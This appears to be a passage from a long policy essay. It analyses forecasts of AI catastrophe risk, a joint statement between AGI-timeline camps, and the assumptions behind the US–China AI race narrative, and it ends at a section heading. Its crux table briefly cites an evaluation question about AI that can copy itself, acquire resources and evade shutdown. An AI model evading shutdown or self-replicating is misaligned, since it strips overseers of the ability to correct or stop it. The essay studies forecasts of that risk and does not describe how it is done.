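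In a survey at the end, members of each group described the other side's best arguments much as that side did, so misunderstanding does not explain the result very well. The groups disagreed about which claims needed defending. Sceptics thought human extinction would require a long chain of events to go wrong, while the concerned group thought survival would require a long chain to go right.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably exceed people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within a thousand years at 40 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 30 per cent. Much of the dispute was about timing, since the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

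### The strongest cruxes

The table shows some of the questions that mattered most to one or both groups. Each figure is a group median, with the concerned group's first and the sceptics' second.

| Question, with an answer due by 2030 | Chance of a yes | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Risk of catastrophe if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an evaluator find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
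| Will three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |

The first question named METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This question did most to bring the groups together. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, one of its two versions would have reduced their disagreement more than any other question. A yes would make the median sceptic ten times as worried but leave the median concerned participant at 25 per cent, partly because some of the concerned participants would be reassured that evaluators had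 caught the problem.

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, became less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's view would not change. Both groups expected that the researchers would not become less worried. That outcome would make only the concerned group more worried, so the question would probably push the groups further apart.

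Many popular topics were poor cruxes. Neither faster American economic growth nor a law requiring tests of AI systems before release would have changed the forecast of the median participant in either group. People can therefore argue about whether AI will soon raise growth without affecting their disagreement about catastrophe.

### What one answer does to two estimates

Bayes' rule helps explain why even a good crux may not bring people's views closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. They agree that an evaluator has a 40 per cent chance of finding dangerous abilities by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Such a finding is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so it multiplies both people's odds of catastrophe by four.

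| | Before | If the evaluator finds them | If the evaluator doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 20% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 49.6 | 14.2 |

Both people have reasoned correctly and agree about how strong the evidence is, yet the finding more than doubles the gap between their estimates. The sceptic's estimate has quadrupled, but it started so low that it is still small. Their estimates would eventually converge with enough evidence, but not after one answer. Five independent findings of the same strength would take the sceptic just above 50 per cent, and ten would put both people above 99.

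Rational people can continue to disagree in this way if they started from different probabilities, as the participants in 2023 clearly did. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start from identical probabilities and everyone knows everyone else's current estimate, but *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the assumption of identical starting points as problematic.

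Real forecasts from the study followed a similar pattern. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9 per cent. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22 per cent and Yael's to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3. If METR did not find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 per cent, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

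Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two people's forecasts into a 22 per cent chance of a yes. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, only one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, answering the question would remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement, which was one of the best results for any question with an answer due by 2030.

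Yael had no reason to expect even that much narrowing. Yael put the chance of a yes at 31.5 per cent, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points. The gap is expected to narrow only when Blake's lower estimate of 15 per cent is included. Anyone who expects an answer to make them less worried on average should already be less worried.

A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1 per cent cannot, without contradicting that forecast, expect more than a 10 per cent chance of raising it to 1 per cent, so the 5 per cent is partly a result of logic and not a failure of the method. Several answers together might close more of the gap, but the researchers did not ask for forecasts that combined them.

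### How the forecasts have held up

These estimates date from the weeks after GPT-4 appeared, and some were unstable even then. After ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first, the concerned group said the disasters would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37 per cent. After about an hour on almost the same question, they said 17 per cent, which was below their starting figure. They also expected new AI policies to change their views very little, but some lowered their estimates during the study because of policy developments.

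The two groups may also have meant different things by a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a die that definitely has a star on one side and might have one on three others. Someone who asks how confident to be in a star could reasonably answer one in six, while someone who asks whether a star could come up might answer four in six. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worried person who counts every plausible one could differ in the same way. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger defends such numbers by arguing that people who debate policy already rely on forecasts but rarely state them.

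Most of the questions run until 2030, and before then they can usually resolve only as yes, so early results will make AI look more eventful than the full set may. Even a dramatic yes may barely affect the dispute about catastrophe. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The concerned group gave this a 10 per cent chance and the sceptics 20. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent after a yes and about 24 per cent after a no, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12 and 0.10 per cent.

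The 2022 tournament gives a better idea of how well each side forecast AI progress. By 2025, the institute could score 38 of its questions, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI:

| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
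| The observed score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did clearly worse on the AI questions, which is a reason to give less weight to the sceptics' expectation of slow progress, but a weaker reason to accept the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The institute found no link between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

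### The joint essay of November 2025

In April 2025, two groups published very different forecasts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described AI automating its own research and quickly overtaking people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet had. Narayanan and Kapoor later discussed in their newsletter of the same name why it was hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

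In July, Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan and the others revised until they all accepted it. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *Common Ground* uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply.

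| Subject | What both sides accepted | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | If it arrived within ten years, AI would not be a normal technology | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it soon |
| Tests of AI | AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this would reveal about AI's ability to do real jobs |
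| AI that improves AI | A rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether automated research would cause one, or a lack of real-world data would slow it down |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only protection | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |

They also agreed that developers should report on their safety measures and accept independent audits, that governments should hire people who understand the technology, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

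This agreement is useful because a government can adopt such policies without first deciding who is right about the 2030s. But opponents can share a mistaken belief, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did when they underestimated AI. The essay's joint forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 could prove too cautious in the same way.

The essay was also not a full adversarial collaboration, because its authors had not agreed on a test. They said they were working on measures to distinguish between their two futures. Kapoor and Narayanan had already written that their view was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. For this to serve as a test, both sides would have to agree on how much of the research AI must do without human help, and by what date.

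### Three questions about the race narrative

Neither project tested whether the United States and China are racing to AGI. The joint essay does not mention China. A few of the 2023 questions were related to this, such as whether one of the top four AI laboratories would be in a non-democracy by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10 per cent chance and the sceptics gave it 20 per cent. Participants also considered a war over Taiwan and an international body for AI standards with both countries as members. But the researchers asked only what the answers would mean for the risk of catastrophe.

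In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised debates into concrete plans. They argue that people will benefit from AI only if rival powers have a stable security system. They propose a strategy but do not set out an agreed way to test what China intends or what export controls achieve.

Supporters and critics of the race narrative could begin with questions like these:

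| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Between January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will China's central government publish a plan that sets a date for building AGI or provides money specifically for it? | Each side names one expert who reads Chinese, and those two choose a third. They decide by majority whether the plan means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. |
| On 31 December 2028, will every Chinese model available to the public score below the best American model that was public a year earlier? | By June 2027, both sides choose an evaluator and a set of unpublished tasks. The evaluator runs both countries' models on them. |
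| If a leading American developer delays a model for at least 90 days for safety reasons, will a Chinese developer release a model better than any public American one within six months of the announcement? | The same evaluator and tasks decide. The question covers the first such delay announced between July 2027 and June 2028, and lapses if there is none. |

A published plan would be evidence that China's government was pursuing AGI as a national goal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supporter of the narrative puts the chance of this at 70 per cent and a critic puts it at 20. They agree that a plan has a 40 per cent chance of appearing if China is pursuing AGI this way and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. If a plan appeared, the supporter would rise to about 95 per cent and the critic to 67, reducing the gap between them from 50 points to 28. If no plan appeared, they would fall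 to about 60 and 14 per cent, reducing the gap to 46. Either outcome would bring them closer because neither started near zero, unlike the sceptics of 2023.

They would have to record the 40 per cent before the deadline. That figure allows for the possibility that China is racing in secret, so the supporter could not later treat the lack of a plan as a sign of concealment, as Team B did with Soviet submarine detection. The critic would have to accept in advance that a plan would be strong evidence, and so could not dismiss it as propaganda.

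The question about a one-year gap tests whether a lead lasts. A yes answer would support the claim that the leading country can stay ahead, but weaken the argument that America must hurry because China is close behind. A no would do the reverse. Both sides should therefore say beforehand which part of the narrative they are testing. The result would apply only to the systems of 2028, and a lead might be easier or harder to keep once AI could do most research by itself.

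The question about a delay matters most to companies that say they cannot slow down because a Chinese rival would overtake them. A single Chinese release after an American delay would be weak evidence for their argument, since the developer might have been about to release its model anyway. The two sides could allow for this by forecasting how likely such a release would be in any six months without a delay. If they put that chance at 10 per cent, and agreed that it would be 30 per cent in the six months after a delay if the companies' argument is right, a release in that period would triple the odds that the argument is right.

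## Checking the race narrative's assumptions about China

Those three forecasting questions run until 2028, but governments and AI companies are already acting on the race narrative. They can do a key assumptions check now. Four of the narrative's premises concern China. The table rates them using only public evidence, so officials with access to secret intelligence might rate them differently.

| Premise | Rating | What would change the rating |
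|---|---|---|
| China's leaders are pursuing AGI as a decisive prize | Unsupported | The state takes chips from several companies for a single AGI project |
| China is close enough behind that an American delay would hand it the lead | Supported with caveats | The gap grows to more than a year, or a Chinese model beats every public American one |
| Export controls preserve the American lead | Supported with caveats | Chinese developers stay within six months of the lead through 2027 with little access to American chips |
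| China would not match American restraint | Unsupported | China rejects or breaks a limit that both sides can verify, or a Chinese developer delays a model to keep to one |

### What China's leaders want from AI

China's leaders give AI high priority. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, also prioritises what Chinese planners call "intelligentised" warfare, according to Janes. President Xi Jinping spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interpreted his presence as part of a push to make AI a pillar of geopolitical strategy.

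The race narrative is true only if China's leaders also believe that whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting advantage, and are trying to build it for that reason.

Their main policy documents contain little sign of such a belief. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is China's most comprehensive national plan for AI. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and is mostly about using AI across the economy. Officials did write in the Five-Year Plan that China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

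The wording is cautious. aisafetychina's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that "exploring" paths suggests neither an early date nor confidence in any one method. The planners also want general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop side by side. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean "general-purpose AI", not necessarily a machine that matches people at everything.

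The line is so short that it fits several theories. An online post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* treats AGI as a declared aim. But its author also thinks the planners don't understand AGI's importance, because they gave it less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The planners may understand the idea and doubt it, or prefer not to publish their plans.

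Some Chinese companies are much more explicit. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. This is good evidence that leading Chinese developers share their American rivals' goal, but weaker evidence that the government does. The state can, however, direct companies when it believes important national interests are at stake. Graylin concedes this in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, although he rejects much of the race narrative.

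Officials have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Arcesati argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. A government could hold either view and want to lead in AI without believing that the first country to reach a particular level of AI wins permanently.

China's support for open-source models is some evidence against the premise. aisafetychina reports that Premier Li Qiang promised in March 2026 to help the country's open-source developers. Xi also encouraged open-source AI at the Shanghai conference, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would probably not want its companies to give away their best models. But Graylin thinks the practice grew out of commercial competition rather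 than a national plan, which makes it weaker evidence of what the leadership believes.

American intelligence officials reportedly heard a much stronger claim in 2017, when Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, warned them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer, which takes the story from The New Yorker. A sales motive would not prove the claim wrong, but officials should not count it as evidence without knowing its source. They should also check whether later warnings of a Chinese project have independent sources, since analysts in 2002 mistook repeated reports from Curveball for confirmation.

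### Why finding no state programme proves little

According to Transformer, China's government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which it would need for a state-led AGI effort on the American scale. Supporters of the race narrative can reply that such a programme would be secret.

As with Soviet submarine detection in 1976, finding no evidence of a secret programme cannot make one more likely. It makes one less likely, and the easier a programme would be for outsiders to notice, the larger the reduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a programme exists, and that nobody would report one that didn't exist. If outsiders had a 10 per cent chance of discovering a real programme, finding nothing would lower the analyst's estimate to about 28 per cent. If they had a 50 per cent chance, it would fall to about 18 per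 cent. Even then, a critic could not treat the lack of evidence as proof that there is no programme.

Officials could conceal a programme's budget or a small research group. It would be harder to hide taking large numbers of scarce chips from Alibaba, Zhipu and their rivals, because those companies' own models would suffer and many employees would know why. The lack of any report of this is therefore stronger evidence against a programme than the lack of a published AGI plan, though it cannot rule out an early programme that needs few chips.

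### How far behind China is

The best public American models are still ahead of the best Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Graylin estimates the gap in months, as does Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. DeepSeek researchers also estimated it in months in internal discussions, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, as summarised in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026).

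Other estimates compare test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) describes Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) includes a Bloomberg Intelligence series. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a later figure. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers American and British government tests of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The scores in the table come from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

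| Estimate | Date in 2026 | How far China was behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| Graylin | Spring | 2 to 3 months |
| McGuire | July | 6 to 8 months |
| DeepSeek researchers | October | 3 to 6 months |
| Stanford's AI Index | April | 2.7 per cent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | 6 per cent |
| China Daily | October | About 3 per cent |
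| Government test of hacking | July | Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, top American models 76.2 |

The percentage gaps can be small even if China is several months behind. This would happen if the best Chinese model always equalled the best American model of seven months earlier. On a new test, the American model might score 60 and the Chinese one 45, a gap of 25 per cent. Once both had almost mastered the test, they might score 97 and 94, a gap of 3 per cent, although China would still be seven months behind. Harder tests, such as the hacking test, leave more room for a difference.

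Estimates in months depend on which two models an analyst compares, because companies release major models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's progress and measure the distance between the lines. All these figures leave out models that companies keep for internal use.

The gap is most plausibly three to eight months. The DeepSeek figure deserves some weight because the researchers gave it privately and had no obvious reason to flatter American companies, though it was made public only secondhand.

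China has far fewer resources for closing the gap. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips will provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's this year, though Nvidia's figure includes chips for customers worldwide. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* put the 2026 AI spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. It also cited a projection that total American spending on AI computing infrastructure would pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. By comparison, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing when Transformer wrote about it.

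Whether a delay would give China the lead depends on who delays and for how long. If only the leading American company pauses, the lead passes to another American company, as long as one is ahead of China. A company that says it can't pause because of China may actually be worried about an American competitor.

If every American developer stopped for three months and China kept its usual pace, a six-month lead would shrink to three. But Chinese developers might not keep that pace, because they learn partly from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. If a halt in American releases cut China's pace by a third, it would take a nine-month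 pause to erase a six-month lead. If American companies kept training and delayed only the releases, their real lead might not shrink.

The premise is therefore reasonable if the whole American industry pauses for a long time, weak if it pauses briefly, and usually false if only one company delays.

### What export controls have achieved

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Graylin argues that the controls have failed, because the gap between American and Chinese AI has since fallen from 12–14 months to two or three. Even if his figures are right, the gap might have closed completely without the controls. The comparison also assumes that the controls kept American chips from Chinese developers, but they often didn't.

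Chinese companies smuggled Nvidia chips into China or rented them in data centres abroad. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that Moonshot used data centres outside China for the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips. So China's progress up to the summer of 2026 is poor evidence of what it could do without American chips.

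A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need an American licence if they use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect will not appear before February 2027.

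The first reports suggest that the rule will hurt Chinese AI developers. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries the story, also reports that Zhipu, now called Z.AI, may delay the release of its GLM-5.5 model from November until 2027.

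Zhipu's delay is weaker evidence for the chip controls than it looks. One of the sources attributed it partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, which had become more effective before the new rule began. OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up their efforts in September. Before Washington announced the rule, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that stopping distillation completely could widen the gap to nine months. If China falls further behind in 2027, supporters of export controls may credit the controls with an effect that came largely from the companies' safeguards.

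Analysts could separate the two causes by comparing Chinese developers. If the chip rule matters, developers that relied most on overseas chips, such as Moonshot, should slow down most. If those that trained mainly on chips inside China slow down just as much, distillation is the more likely explanation.

Beijing has also limited the supply of American chips, restricting imports to help China's own chip industry after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that China had bought no H200s. So some of China's chip shortage would probably remain even if the United States lifted its controls.

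The long-term effect is harder to predict. Graylin estimates that China's chip industry is still one or two generations behind, but export controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from it. The controls could preserve the American lead for a few years and make it easier for China to catch up later. The premise's rating is justified for the next year or two, while China has few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

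### Whether China would match American restraint

AI companies often argue that they cannot slow down because China won't. China has some obvious reasons to keep going. It is behind, and a pause by the United States alone would give it a chance to catch up. McGuire says its developers exploit every available way to stay close. China's support for open-source models would also make restraint harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

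Graylin replies that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and is slowing its own developers by limiting their purchases of Nvidia chips. The regulation is relevant because it shows that the government can make companies obey. But Beijing limited chip purchases to build up a domestic industry that would give it more computing power in the long run, so the limits are not a sign of restraint.

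Chinese leaders talk about the risks. At the Shanghai conference, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, Xinhua reported. He also urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security too far in AI, an apparent criticism of American controls. The Five-Year Plan includes monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI risks, but the only dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Given these statements, Chinese officials could defend a safety agreement at home. But such statements are easy to make, and Xi did not offer to delay a model.

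Nobody has tested the premise by offering China a specific limit that both sides could verify. Transformer reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI in the spring of 2026, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Analysts would learn more from a refusal than from a general speech, provided the United States would accept the same offer itself.

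Graylin thinks Washington misunderstands the incentives by treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. He prefers to model it as a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In that game, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to.

Suppose, with invented scores, that each country gets 10 if both hold back, 4 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. The remaining score, for racing while the other holds back, determines which game they are playing:

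| Score for racing alone | Game | When holding back is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Stag hunt | When the rival is more than 57 per cent likely to hold back too |
| 12 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never, in a single round |

In the stag hunt, a side that holds back earns 10 points if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. A side that races earns 7 points if its rival holds back and 4 if the rival also races. Holding back therefore has the higher expected score only when a side thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Inspections that made cheating easy to detect could raise each side's confidence above this level.

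So China's likely response depends on how much its leaders think a country would gain by racing alone, and therefore on whether they think AGI would give it a decisive advantage. Graylin also argues that cooperation is worthwhile because the two countries will deal with each other many times. This is less reassuring if one of them believes that winning a single round would end the contest.

### The assumptions behind "China is not racing"

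The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* counters the race narrative by arguing that American companies are pursuing AGI while China pursues long-term development. This argument depends on the assumptions that published plans reveal China's priorities and that those priorities will not change as AI improves.

The premise about published plans is supported with caveats. Five-Year Plans influence budgets, regulations and officials' careers, so they are more than propaganda. The latest plan also repeats many phrases from the AI+ Initiative, which suggests a settled policy. But a plan for the whole economy would probably not describe a secret project, and it reveals little about what companies will do. Graylin writes that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before they became famous in January 2025.

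Plans are also an unreliable guide to results. China's stated priority is AI adoption, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds contradictory evidence on whether it leads the United States in this. In a 2024 survey, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations and 65 per cent of American ones said they used generative AI. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 per cent in the United States. China clearly leads in factory robots, with more than five times as many in operation as the United States in 2024.

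The premise that China's priorities will stay the same is unsupported, because they have already shifted. The previous Five-Year Plan treated AI mainly as a field of advanced research, while the current one focuses on using it. AGI was absent from the AI+ Initiative in August 2025 but appeared in the Five-Year Plan seven months later.

China's present strategy may also reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If China concentrates on cheap, practical AI because it lacks chips, it might choose differently once Huawei can supply enough of them. It might also change course if American systems began to do most AI research by themselves. Supporters of the counter-narrative should say what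 they would expect China to do in that case. If Chinese leaders still put most new computing power into industry after such an advance, the counter-narrative's premise would deserve a better rating.

The counter-narrative also oversimplifies the present, because the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI. A more accurate claim is that some Chinese companies are racing to AGI with limited resources, and that there is no good public evidence that the state has adopted their goal.

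### Mirror-imaging in both directions

Americans who believe AGI will be decisive can easily assume that China's leaders believe it too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Several prominent Chinese scientists also think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, which would make ever larger language models a less obvious route to it.

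Critics of the race narrative can make the same mistake. Someone who considers AGI a distraction may assume that sensible officials in Beijing agree. Someone who fears losing control of AI may assume that Xi means the same thing by "human control", but he may be at least as concerned with the Party's control of information. It would be wrong to assume that Chinese leaders must be more cautious because they think differently, just as Team B was wrong to assume that Soviet leaders must be more aggressive for that reason.

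One way to catch this error is to judge the United States by the same kind of evidence. The US Commerce Department has restricted access to what a press release from its export control bureau, BIS (2026), calls "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Morrison Foerster describes these goods simply as advanced computing chips, so the phrase is no evidence that Washington has a programme to build superintelligence, though a Chinese analyst could reasonably read it that way. An American who takes *tongyong rengong zhineng* as proof of a race to AGI may be making the same mistake.

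The comparison also weakens the counter-narrative's argument from China's official plans. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan concentrated on spreading American technology, and Sriram Krishnan, an administration adviser, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. A reader who relied on official plans might therefore have concluded that the American government was not racing to AGI either, even as American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

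Statements like these can also change what the other side does. The AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Anyone who repeats this check should therefore ask whether a new sign of Chinese racing is a response to American policy. If so, a change in that policy might reverse the racing.

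## Checking its assumptions about AGI and the value of being first

The race narrative also depends on four premises about AGI that would matter in a race with any country. The table uses the same scale to rate them on public evidence.

| Premise | Rating | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Supported with caveats | AI stops improving at open-ended work, or employers begin handing whole jobs to it |
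| AGI is a point that one side reaches first, not a gradual spread | Unsupported | AI runs whole research projects without human direction, and progress keeps speeding up on a fixed amount of computing power |
| The first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage | Unsupported | The leader's margin, measured in months, grows after AI takes over most of its research |
| Going faster adds less danger than letting the rival lead | Unsupported | A leading company gives up part of its lead to fix a safety problem, and the fix works |

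### How near AGI is

A claim that AGI is "near" can't be checked without a date, so here it means before 2031. METR measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, after a little over six more doublings, in autumn 2028.

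Errors in measuring the horizon would not change this date much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. It found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. An error of that size in the horizons would move the date by about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI progressed from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. This casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part, because difficulty rose steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes.

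The bigger problem is that much real work has no checkable answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with in-house data from OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. At that standard, the trend implied that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks in September. This was 133 times the length OpenAI had measured on its own work, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratio fell to 33.

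AI would need about 13 doublings to get from 12 minutes to a working year. This would take four years at METR's pace, until late 2030, but 13 years at one doubling a year. The date therefore depends mainly on how fast AI improves at ordinary work. Naam found that OpenAI's in-house figure grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October, though four months is too short to establish a rate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

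Forecasts of AGI differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters define it differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "minimal AGI" a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported in November 2026. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

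*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, cites a panel of specialists and superforecasters whose median date for AGI is 2050. Their definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost.

The panel's date is probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most and AI specialists underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same way gives a date between 2028 and 2035. Company leaders also raise money on the promise of AGI, which is another reason to discount their forecasts.

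The evidence therefore supports the premise with caveats. By 2031, AI will probably match people at most mental work with checkable answers. It could also match them at the rest by then, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Whether AGI has a finish line

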